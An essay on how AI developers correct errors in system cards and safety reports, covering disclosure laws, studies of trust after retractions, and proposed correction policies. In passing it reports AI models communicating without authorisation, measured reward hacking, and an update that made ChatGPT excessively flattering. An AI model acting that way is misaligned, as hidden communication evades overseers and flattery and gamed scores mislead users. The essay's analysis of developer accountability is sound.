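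OpenAI also disclosed in stages. It announced its incident on 21 July and, according to Casar's letter, published a full technical report on 26 August. The letter also cites OpenAI's own account that one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May but did not escalate it. The longest delay therefore came before anyone was weighing the speed of disclosure against its accuracy.

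While an explanation is still uncertain, it seems best for a developer to list the possibilities it hasn't ruled out, including the least flattering. False reassurance can do more harm than a false alarm. If Anthropic had said in July that its models might be at fault and later cleared them, it would have been somewhat embarrassed. Because it reassured people first, anyone deciding in August how far to trust Mythos 5 had a more favourable account than the evidence supported. But readers will learn to ignore a company that suspects the worst after every incident.

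### What the law requires

Most of these duties are voluntary. Laws written for advanced AI mostly forbid misleading statements and require new documents at set points, and they contain little about correcting old ones.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A covered company may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The larger companies also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies.

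SB 53 exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. For a covered model, a rating like the one Anthropic gave on weapons in February would probably be exempt, since the staff who wrote it apparently didn't know that the filters were off. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a company to correct an honest statement after learning that it was wrong, and it is unsettled whether leaving the statement online counts as making it again.

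The duties to update are narrower. A company must publish a safety report, which can be part of a system card, when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. A larger company must review its safety framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Covered companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and may amend the report if they learn more. Anthropic's July incidents probably fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury, a realised catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control.

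SB 53 does not automatically make Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy enforceable. Anthropic states in the policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily breach the framework that California enforces, though it could still mislead people.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The attorney general will be able to sue over false statements and missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

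The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes much closer to a duty to correct. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models must write a report for the EU's AI Office explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. They promise to update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification, such as a serious incident involving the model or a similar model. Anthropic's September finding about Mythos 5 looks like such a case.

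The code also requires the company to add a changelog explaining how and why the report changed, with a version number and a date, and to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it. The company must finish the update within a reasonable time, but the code sets no fixed deadline. The public may never see the updated report, because signatories have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

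Older laws fill some of the gaps. In the United States, securities regulation Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. Some courts also require companies to correct past statements. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court recognised a duty to correct a statement within a reasonable time after a company discovers that it was false when made, but rejected a general duty to update forecasts that later events make wrong. System cards make nearly the same distinction between corrections and updates. Investors who sue for fraud must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake carries much less legal risk if the company corrects it promptly than if it leaves it in place.

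Under consumer law, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim without proving intent, as long as the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing had measured its accuracy at 53%. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and required it to email eligible customers about the order, so that the correction reached people who had already relied on the number.

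## Does admitting an error cost trust?

The law seldom obliges a developer to correct an honest mistake, so most corrections depend on whether the company thinks it can accept the consequences. It may fear that customers, investors and regulators will trust it less. No published experiment seems to have tested this with an AI developer that admits a wrong score or safety conclusion. The closest evidence is about scientists and news outlets. Scientists who admit an error mostly keep their reputation, and sometimes improve it, but a news outlet that retracted a story lost a little trust.

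### How people judge scientists

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate the ability and ethics of an imaginary Researcher X, who had found and published an interesting result, and then to rate them again after various later events. The table gives some of the changes as Cohen's *d*, the difference in average ratings measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

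| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another scientist repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated the study, failed, and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated the study, failed, and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other topics without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing the failed replication helped X's reputation at least as much as publishing a successful one, although people then thought the original result was less likely to be true. Never trying to replicate the result harmed X's reputation most, and a developer does roughly the same thing if it never reruns a score it published at launch.

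X's ratings fell slightly to moderately when another scientist failed to replicate X's result, and fell furthest if X criticised the replication. They rose if X accepted that the original result might be wrong or investigated why the two studies differed. A smaller survey of 313 psychology researchers gave similar results, except that these researchers were more forgiving of a colleague who moved on.

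*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites the same survey as a sign that scientists may be right to worry about failed replications. Both readings can be true, because a failed replication does some damage by itself and the scientist's response can undo it. But respondents knew nothing else about X, and a study can fail to replicate even if the scientist did everything properly, whereas a developer that types 84% instead of 74% is at fault for the error.

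Scientists seem to expect others to judge them more harshly for a failed replication than they would judge someone else. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine a failed replication of their own finding or someone else's. In some versions the original scientist then wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", and in others that the effect was still real. The participants rated the damage to the original scientist's reputation from 1 to 5.

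Respondents expected an average damage rating of 2.87 for themselves but gave other people 2.24, a gap of about one standard deviation. When they judged someone else, admitting the error lowered the rating from 2.38 to 2.09, about half a standard deviation. When they imagined their own case, they expected admission to make almost no difference (2.85 against 2.90).

Some of the gap may come from people describing how they ought to judge a colleague, not how they would. Many of the scientists came to the survey through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been more common. The study also didn't include a version in which the original scientist said nothing, so it shows that admitting an error is better than denying it, but not that it is better than silence.

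*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) includes that comparison in the second of its two experiments with German-speaking members of the public. People read an interview with a fictional psychologist who expressed doubts about one of his old studies, said he had no doubts, or didn't mention the matter. The table shows their average ratings on a six-point scale.

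| The psychologist | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of future work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed doubts | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |
| Didn't mention doubts | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| Said he had no doubts | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |

The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Expressing doubts therefore didn't hurt the psychologist, but it didn't clearly help him more than saying nothing either. Only claiming to have no doubts hurt him.

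But expressing doubts is milder than admitting a definite mistake. In an earlier experiment by Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, which Altenmüller and colleagues describe, a science blogger admitted that he had overstated some results. Readers rated him higher on integrity and benevolence, but lower on expertise, than when he admitted nothing. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that their psychologist sounded like someone who had learned better methods, while the blogger seemed to have made a careless mistake that he might repeat. Most errors in system cards are more like the blogger's than the psychologist's.

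### Citations after a retraction

Citations are a better test of trust than surveys, where people can easily say they admire honesty, because a scientist who distrusts a colleague can stop citing that colleague's work. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied 1,423 retractions in a large citation database in *The Retraction Penalty*. In 312 cases (21.9%), authors had reported the error themselves.

The main analysis covered 667 retracted papers whose authors had only one retraction each, and 45,039 earlier papers by the same people. It compared each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had nearly the same citation history before the retraction. If the authors had not reported the error, their earlier papers received 4.7% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers in the first two years after the retraction, and 12.5% fewer after five years or more. If they had reported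 it, there was no statistically significant loss, and the estimate after five years was close to zero.

The retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its yearly citations in the long run, whether or not its authors had reported the error themselves. Self-reporting seems to have protected the authors' other work but not the wrong claim, which is how a correction should work.

But the authors who reported their own errors were not a random sample. People who fake data rarely report themselves, so self-reported errors are probably more often honest mistakes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the result.

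Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that citations to researchers' earlier papers on other topics fell by 8.2% after a retraction for an honest mistake, such as contaminated samples, and by 17.6% after one for misconduct. They compared 376 researchers at US medical schools who had had a paper retracted with 759 who had published in the same journal issues. They left out earlier papers on the same topic as the retracted one because a retraction can put people off a whole topic.

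| | After a mistake | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter of authors | −7.6% | −17.4% |
| Other authors | −9.2% | −9.5% |

Famous scientists were penalized about twice as heavily for misconduct as for a mistake. In MIT News' *How retractions hurt scientists’ credibility*, Bonatti said that "the mighty fall further, because they were standing taller to begin with". Everyone else seems to have been penalized almost equally for both, though the estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise.

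Lu and colleagues found no loss after self-reported errors, while Azoulay and colleagues found an 8.2% loss after honest ones. Both results can be right because an honest mistake is often discovered by someone else. If a journalist finds a developer's honest typo, the company should expect a reaction closer to the 8.2% loss.

### How readers judge a news outlet

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed that included a post from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) about a Canadian who had become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The CBC had really published such a story and later retracted it. Participants then saw a second feed with the CBC's retraction, an outsider's post questioning the story, both, or neither.

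| Second feed | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outsider's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, question first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Both changes are measured on four-point scales, relative to people who saw neither post. Of those people, 63.3% thought the claim accurate, compared with 53.2% after the outsider's question and 19.0% after the retraction. Trust fell much less than belief, by 0.12 standard deviations against 0.91. A 0.11-point drop in trust equals about one reader in nine moving down one step, for instance from a "fair amount" of trust to "not very much".

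The retraction seems to have reduced trust in the CBC more than the outsider's question did. This doesn't show that admitting an error is worse than having someone else expose it, because the CBC admitted that its reporting "fell short of our standards", while the outsider only asked why it had relied on such a source. Trust also fell furthest among people who trusted the news media most, so a correction might most disappoint a company's keenest customers.

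Freitag and colleagues used a single story from an outlet that few Americans know well, and measured trust straight afterwards. A minor error may reduce trust less. They mention a Swedish experiment in which correcting the cost of a water park made no difference to trust. Any reminder that false claims circulate may also lower trust, whoever made them. In the two experiments in *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking*, with 1,472 people in Chile, fact-checks of political claims corrected people's beliefs but made them trust the news less.

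Two of these papers contain small errors that don't change their conclusions. In the accepted manuscript, Freitag and colleagues give the 0.11 drop in trust a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.11, which should probably end at 0.16. Fetterman and Sassenberg report one effect of admission as 0.20, but their test statistic implies 0.02.

### Why the results differ

Azoulay and colleagues explain the penalty for a retraction with a simple model of learning. Suppose people think there is a probability *p* that a scientist is careful, and careless scientists have *α* times as many retractions as careful ones. After one retraction, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, lowers *p* to

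*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*α*)

If *p* is 80% and *α* is 2, trust falls to 67%. If *α* is 6, which might describe misconduct, it falls to 40%.

The formula doesn't account for who revealed the error, but a small extension can. Suppose careless companies make twice as many errors as careful ones. Careful companies report 80% of their errors and careless ones report 20%, and outsiders are equally likely to find any unreported error. A careless company then self-reports half as many errors as a careful one (2 × 20%/80%), so *α* is 0.5 and trust rises when a company reports an error itself. Outsiders expose eight times as many errors at a careless company as at a careful one (2 × 80%/20%), so *α* is 8 and trust falls when they expose one.

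| What people learn | Trust if all companies report equally often | Trust if careful companies report more often |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 80% |
| The company reports its own error | 67% | 89% |
| An outsider exposes the error | 67% | 33% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same admission could raise trust with one audience and lower it with another. Scientists know that colleagues who report their own mistakes tend to be careful, so they may react as in the last column. Americans reading about the CBC probably didn't know how often it or its rivals corrected themselves, so they mostly learned from the retraction that the CBC had got something wrong.

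The studies also measured different qualities. Admitting an error is good evidence of honesty but poor evidence of competence, which is why Hendriks's blogger came across as more honest but less competent. Freitag and colleagues asked whether the CBC would report the news "fully, accurately, and fairly", which covers both qualities. Readers may also more readily credit a named person with honesty than an organisation, where the person who signs the correction often didn't make the mistake.

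The comparison group matters too. Scientists who admitted an error were often rated better than scientists who denied or dismissed one, but the CBC was rated worse by readers who saw its correction than by readers who never learned of the error. A company deciding whether to correct a mistake that nobody has noticed is in the CBC's position. Once an outsider has published the mistake, the company's choice is closer to the one the scientists faced in Fetterman and Sassenberg's survey.

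### What carries over to AI companies

Recent research on AI companies is mostly about openness in general. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025), 600 people in Singapore rated descriptions of imaginary companies in February 2024. A company that fully explained how its technology worked scored 1.82 points higher than one that gave no explanation. That was about thirteen times the 0.14-point advantage of a company whose technology coped with a wide variety of complex situations over one whose technology handled only standard ones.

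None of those companies had made a mistake, though, and people were not shown anything embarrassing that the openness had revealed. People often value disclosure in general but think less of whoever discloses something. Schilke and Reimann (2025) argue in *The Transparency Dilemma* that people are trusted less when they disclose that they used AI for a task. Freitag and colleagues note a similar inconsistency about news. People say they value outlets that admit mistakes, but in the Swedish experiment they did not report more trust in a corrected article.

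A company also has more to lose than a scientist by admitting an error. Customers can quickly switch to a rival's model, and the rival can quote the correction in its sales pitch while its own errors stay hidden. Ranking developers by their number of published corrections would probably make Anthropic look like one of the most careless, because it publishes so many changelogs. That comparison becomes more misleading as one company publishes more corrections while the others stay silent.

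But many of a developer's most important customers are businesses that run their own tests. They are more like the scientists Lu and colleagues studied than the Twitter users Freitag and colleagues studied, since they know that every developer makes mistakes and can find some of those mistakes themselves. If a business finds a wrong score that the developer knew about and didn't disclose, it has good reason to doubt the rest of the card.

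A company is probably most tempted to stay quiet about an error just before it sells shares to the public. A correction would lower the price at once, while the error might be exposed only after the sale, if at all. Securities law, however, gives the company a reason to correct the error. None of the studies here measured sales, share prices or contracts, so any estimate of the commercial cost is a guess.

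OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra allows a rough comparison, because within a week the company changed one document silently and another openly. The silent changes to the launch post led to a *Fortune* headline about OpenAI "quietly" boosting scores, and The Next Web linked them to the accusations against Meta over Llama 4. Two days after *Fortune*'s article, IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026) retold the story for Chinese readers. It opened with the changes that made Astra look better and lowered Anthropic's scores, although the last copies of the post had raised two of Anthropic's scores.

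On 9 September OpenAI added dated entries to the change log of Astra's system card. In one, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This clarification matters more to safety than a tenth of a point on a coding test, but it doesn't seem to have led to hostile press coverage. That may be because OpenAI announced it, or because few journalists read change logs and the entry changed no headline score.

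In an earlier case, however, full disclosure gave OpenAI a worse headline than a vaguer apology would have. In April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and withdrew it three days later. On 2 May it published an account of what went wrong and disclosed that some expert testers had raised concerns before the release. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) took its headline from that admission. Outsiders could see that ChatGPT flattered people, but they learned about the ignored warnings from OpenAI.

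These three episodes all happened at OpenAI, and they differ in much more than whether the company disclosed the change. They illustrate both reactions but can't show which is more common.

### Trust and deserved trust

In Freitag and colleagues' study, the people who saw neither the retraction nor the outsider's question trusted the CBC most, and 63.3% of them thought the false claim was accurate. A company that cared only about maximising trust could conclude that it should stay silent about its errors as long as nobody else finds out about them.

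Trust helps people only when it matches how reliable the source is. Philosophers distinguish being trusted from being trustworthy, which means meriting reliance. Readers who learn that an outlet relied on a bad source have a reason to trust it slightly less, so part of the 0.11-point drop may be justified. Azoulay and colleagues similarly interpret the fall in citations as scientists learning about the quality of an author's other work. Customers who became warier of Claude Mythos 5 after Anthropic's September revision were also better informed than they had been in July.

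Members of the CBC study's team accepted in Nieman Lab, a journalism publication, that corrections may hurt news outlets' credibility in the short term, but argued that this "is a risk they should be willing to take". The argument is stronger for AI developers' safety claims, because a hospital or a government may decide how to use a model based on its system card, while a reader who wrongly believes a news story about ISIS usually has no decision to make.

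Admitting errors can also produce undeserved trust. In Altenmüller and colleagues' first experiment, people found the psychologist's future work much more credible if he promised to adopt some reforms meant to make research more reliable than if he refused, but no more credible if he promised to adopt many than if he promised to adopt a few. In Ebersole and colleagues' survey, people became slightly more confident in X's original result when X responded to a failed replication with a follow-up study, although they didn't know how that study turned out.

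A company could exploit this by apologising prominently for a trivial error and promising a review, while leaving a more serious error in a footnote. A survey would still show that trust had risen. Companies and researchers who want to know whether corrections are working should therefore ask people for predictions that can be checked, such as how likely it is that an outsider who repeats a developer's next published test will get a similar score, and compare the answers with what happens.

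## What should a developer's correction policy say?

In September 2026, OpenAI logged its changes to the GPT-6 Astra system card but changed the launch post for the same model without logging it. A written policy would at least make a company treat both documents alike. The options range from editing silently to keeping every old version with a notice on it, and AI companies, publishers and software projects have tried all of them.

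### Ways to handle a change

Silent editing makes most sense in the first hours after a page goes online. OpenAI put the Astra post online shortly after 2 p.m., but its account on X didn't link to it until 3:32, and Forlini found that the link then returned an error. OpenAI could reasonably say that a page almost nobody could open wasn't yet a published claim. But it kept changing the scores after readers could open the post and journalists had begun comparing copies. A policy could allow silent changes only until the company first links to a page. Logging a change takes a minute, so there is little reason to skip it except to hide something. Aquarius and colleagues suspect that publishers sometimes use silent edits as a shortcut to "repair" more serious problems.

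Software projects use version control tools to log every change with the text before and after, the person who made it, the time, and a message explaining why. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, Sergey Samsonau's 2026 proposal, would run science the same way, so that a correction becomes a routine entry such as "fixed off-by-one error in Table 3 sample sizes". The advantage for an AI developer is that nobody has to judge which changes matter, a judgement that could be biased in the company's favour.

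Long change histories are hard for readers to use. Samsonau's own example, the plotting library matplotlib, has tens of thousands of recorded changes, and he concedes that most people can't make practical use of a history that long. He expects AI to summarise such histories, though he thinks its ability to do this for scientific reasoning is still emerging. He also acknowledges that critical security flaws have survived for a long time in widely used open-source libraries, so a public record doesn't mean that anyone is checking it. The "forkable" part of the proposal, in which critics copy the work and develop their own version, fits system cards badly because a critic who copies the card doesn't get the test logs behind it.

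A policy can grade correction notices by materiality to help readers focus on the errors that matter. According to its blog post *Amending the Scientific Record*, the publisher MDPI records minor corrections in a footnote or at the end of the article, and for major ones it republishes the article with a separate notice listing every change. An easy way to record small changes also removes an excuse for making them silently. Aquarius and colleagues think MDPI's minor-correction category may have helped to end its practice of quietly moving articles out of special issues, although by then they had also publicly criticised the practice.

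The weakness of grading errors by severity is that someone has to judge it. MDPI grades a change by whether it affects the scientific content, so the special-issue moves counted as minor even though they affected whether an index kept listing the journal. An AI company grading its own errors would have a stronger motive than MDPI to call them minor.

Newspapers have printed corrections in a fixed place for decades. *The Guardian* has run a "Corrections and clarifications" column since 1997. Regular readers know where to look, and a column full of small mistakes makes any single one less embarrassing. But a column only helps if errors reach it. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, checked ten daily newspapers in 2007 and found that 98% of 1,220 articles with factual errors never got a correction. The papers were also no more likely to correct the worst errors than the rest.

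The strictest policy freezes every published version, puts a notice on each old copy, and retracts claims that nobody should rely on any longer. COPE asks journals to link a retraction notice to all online versions of the article. The JAMA Network also replaces the paper when an honest error runs throughout it. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract (and replace) cardiac rehab study in JAMA journal* (2016) describes a study with errors in the text, a table, a figure and several supplementary tables. A list of that many corrections is hard to follow, so the journal retracted the study and published a corrected one. A supplement included both versions, with the errors highlighted in the old one and the corrections in the new one.

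Retraction would have suited the Claude 4 chapter on reward hacking, where the rates, the caption and the comparison between models all depended on one faulty measurement. It is too much for smaller errors, and COPE advises against it when the main findings are still reliable and a correction would fix the problem.

Freezing has practical drawbacks. A company has to keep every old file online and label each one whenever it finds an error. Labelling a file also changes its hash, so it would no longer match one a researcher had saved from the original. It is better to put the label on a new cover page and keep an untouched copy next to the labelled one. Sometimes a company will have to remove something dangerous from an old card, such as a technique for getting round a safeguard, and should then say that it has removed a passage and why. Labels also won't appear on copies people have already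 downloaded. Still, the alternative is the situation with the Opus 4.6 card, which has three copies at three addresses and no warning on the outdated ones.

A developer can combine these approaches by freezing every version, logging every change, and publishing a separate notice only for material errors. It would still have to decide which errors are material.

### A test of materiality

Two people applying the policy should usually agree on whether a change needs a full notice. The policy could require one for any change that exceeds the stated uncertainty, alters a ranking, crosses a risk threshold or reverses a headline claim. The table applies this test to three changes: the MMMU-Pro score in the Opus 4.6 card, Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp score, and Astra's hallucination rate.

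| Change | Exceeds the uncertainty? | Alters a ranking? | Crosses a risk threshold? | Reverses a headline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.7% to 70.6% | No | Could only make or break a tie | No | No |
| 74.72% to 74.01% | Probably not | Only if a rival scored in between | No | No |
| 4.2% to 2% | Nobody outside OpenAI can tell | No, Astra still beat Sol | None applies | No |

Every changelog entry should give the cause of the change, however small. The change to the MMMU-Pro score is trivial, and one line is enough to record it, but Anthropic gave no reason for it, so readers can't tell whether the same cause affected other scores.

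Noise between runs is a poor yardstick for the BrowseComp correction. The change of 0.71 points is not clearly larger than noise, since BrowseComp has 1,266 questions and the standard deviation between runs of a model scoring 74% is therefore at most √(0.74 × 0.26/1,266), or 1.2 points, and probably about half that. But Anthropic marked nine answers from the same run as wrong rather than running the questions again, so the size of the error is known almost exactly. Leaked answers can also only raise a score. Small errors that all raise scores add up across many benchmarks, while noise tends to cancel out.

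The leaks behind Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp change also mattered to everyone else who used the benchmark. It therefore seems worth adding a fifth question that asks whether the cause of a change could have affected other published results. By that test, Sonnet 4.6's change would deserve a notice, and Anthropic did write a blog post about the leaks.

The "reverse a headline" test is too weak and fails on the hallucination rate. On a strict reading, it gives no clear yes for the change from 4.2% to 2%, because Sol's rate also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and Astra stayed ahead. Yet Astra went from hallucinating about a third as often as Sol to about a fifth as often, and a company that planned its checking around two false answers in every hundred would have met twice as many. A better test is whether somebody who had quoted the old figure would now have to write something noticeably different. Halving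 or doubling an error rate should always count.

OpenAI's defence was that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. If this test had that much noise, a rate of 4.2% could hardly be distinguished from zero, and OpenAI should not have reported it to a decimal place. A policy should treat a change as material whenever the developer, like OpenAI here, never stated the uncertainty. That would also give developers a reason to state it.

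Risk thresholds are harder still. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

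The public sentence was true by a margin of 0.03 on that indicator, so a literal test would find no error. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean there was some distance left to go. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A sensible rule is that a claim needs correcting if the developer's own range of estimates includes the threshold and the published wording implies that it doesn't.

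Even that rule will produce arguments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's later estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that helps to build better AI.) With a range that wide, an estimate can stay close to a threshold for months. A company can also move the threshold. In August Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, predicted that a lab whose model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even then. A correction policy can't force them to, but it can require them to log a changed threshold like a changed score, with the old value next to the new one.

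### From a report to a notice

People who find an error need somewhere to send it. An email address would do, but a public list of reports is better, because others can add evidence and see how long a report has gone unanswered.

Inviting error reports could bring in more than a developer can check. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long sent small cheques to readers who find mistakes in his books. In November 2026 Newsroom America reported that he had temporarily stopped accepting reports because language models let readers produce them faster than he could check them. Software projects that pay for reports of security flaws have had similar trouble. An AI company has far more staff than Knuth and can use its own models to sort the reports. It can also require each report to identify the claim, the page and the evidence.

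Cheap checking helps developers too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, planted errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies and measured how many of them AI models found. In early 2025 the models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best ones found about five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. The 99% figure is for papers with a single planted error and doesn't measure false alarms, and real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. But outsiders will soon be able to check every system card on the day it comes out for very little money, so a developer might as well check it before publishing.

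The policy should also set time limits. COPE asks journals to publish notices as soon as possible but sets no deadline, although its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that concerns about timeliness were one reason for its 2025 revision. A developer could promise to answer every specific report within two working days by fixing the error, explaining why it disagrees, or saying that it is still checking. If it is still checking and the error would be material, it should post a warning beside the claim the same day. A 45-day limit for the final decision looks realistic. In two hard cases, Epoch AI took 32 days after its warning to correct FrontierMath, and Anthropic took 41 days to reassess its July diagnosis. A company that needs longer could publicly explain the delay.

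The notice itself can be short. For Plover, the imaginary model whose 74% somebody typed as 84%, it might read:

> Correction, 14 March. We gave Plover's coding score as 84%. The correct score is 74%. A member of staff mistyped the figure when copying it from the test log. Plover ranks third in the chart on page 12, where we had placed it first. Rosa Lind, a reader, reported the error on 12 March. Our launch post and our posts on X on 2 March had the same error, and we have corrected them.

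A developer's correction policy should require each correction to give the old value, the new value, the cause of the error and who found it. The correction should also say whether any ranking changes, because whoever writes that sentence has to look for everything that depended on the wrong number. Anthropic didn't do this with the Claude 4 system card, and a caption in the card is still wrong.

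Naming the person who found an error credits them and shows readers whether the company's own checks work. If outsiders find nearly every material error, those checks are not good enough. Some people, such as employees of a rival or of the company itself, will want to stay anonymous. In those cases, the company can simply state whether the report came from inside or outside.

Each version of a document should have a permanent address, and a separate address should always lead to the newest version. Scholastica, which makes journal publishing software, recommends a visible banner on the article with a permanent link to the correction notice, and a link from the notice back to the article. A small data file listing the corrections would let reference managers and AI assistants find them as well.

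Some people have already acted on the wrong claim and won't come back to the page. A company can email its business customers, as Workado had to under its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Not every correction needs an email, but the one to Fable 5's best setting on Vending-Bench probably did, since customers could act on it at once. A correction to a safety conclusion should also go to the outside evaluators and government bodies that received the original.

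Corrections should also appear wherever the company made the claim. On 3 September OpenAI's X account and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, both posted the link to the Astra announcement. A changelog entry in the system card won't reach people who saw only those posts. The company should reply to its original post with the correction and leave the original up, because deleting it would leave posts that quote it without their source. Altman did correct the GPT-5 charts on social media, but people who watch only the livestream recording won't see that correction. The company could fix this by adding a line to the video's description. The same rule should apply to staff who announce results from personal accounts, since readers treat those posts as the company's.

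### Who decides

Journals don't let authors decide whether to retract their own papers, and newspapers can have someone other than the reporter judge complaints about a story. *The Guardian* gives that job to a readers' editor, whom only the trust that owns the paper can dismiss. An AI company could copy this by appointing a corrections editor outside the research and product teams. The editor would need the authority to post a warning without the launch team's agreement, and only the board should be able to remove them.

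Independence doesn't guarantee agreement about what needs correcting. Russell Poldrack checked a paper by Jan Wessel, one of the first reviewed by a project that pays people to find errors, and The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, interviewed them both about it. The journal decided that the errors weren't serious enough for a correction. That may well have been right, but a changelog would have given the editor an option between a formal notice and nothing.

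A corrections editor is enough for scores and training facts, because these can usually be checked against the test logs. An editor isn't enough for safety conclusions, because correcting one would mean an employee overruling senior colleagues on a matter of judgement. An outside assessor is better placed to do that. If the company still disagrees, it should publish the assessor's view next to its own conclusion and leave both up.

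### Paying people to find errors

Corrections depend on somebody looking for errors. In 2013 a student, Thomas Herndon, found mistakes in an influential paper on government debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff only because he had tried to reproduce it. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by Dementia Researcher, "We cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors."

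Elson and his colleagues started the ERROR project in February 2024. It pays reviewers to check highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, for mistakes in the code, statistics and citations. The University of Bern's *ERROR* describes the project as modelled on the bug bounties that technology companies pay for security flaws, with larger payments for more severe errors. Authors have to agree to take part, and they are paid too. In *The ERROR project*, on a Columbia University statistics blog, Elson explained that reviewers and authors both get bonuses even when the reviewer finds minor errors, because he expects most published research to contain some.

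The project needs authors' consent to check their papers, which makes it hard to estimate how common errors are. Few of the authors it approached had replied when *Nature* wrote about it, and those who agree are probably more careful or more confident than average. The project can still correct the papers it checks, and it hoped to extend the checks to AI research.

An AI developer could run the same scheme on its own system cards without anyone else's consent. Several developers already pay for reports of security flaws. If the payment depended on how serious the error was, finders would have a reason to argue that it was serious, which would balance the company's interest in calling it minor. Paying only for confirmed errors would discourage some of the reports that could otherwise overwhelm the company, as they did Knuth.

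Outsiders can only find errors that the published text and data reveal, though. Reinhart and Rogoff helped by sharing their data. Nobody reading the Opus 4.5 card could have discovered that Anthropic had trained the model on the test puzzles. Finding errors like that takes access to the company's records.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR had some of this access before the agreements of late 2026. In March it published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the later version, and promised another review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. METR's review of the February report on automated research, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), drew on material that included five passages Anthropic had cut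 from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outside reviewer who comments on a draft can get an error fixed before most readers see it, which is better than publishing a correction notice later.

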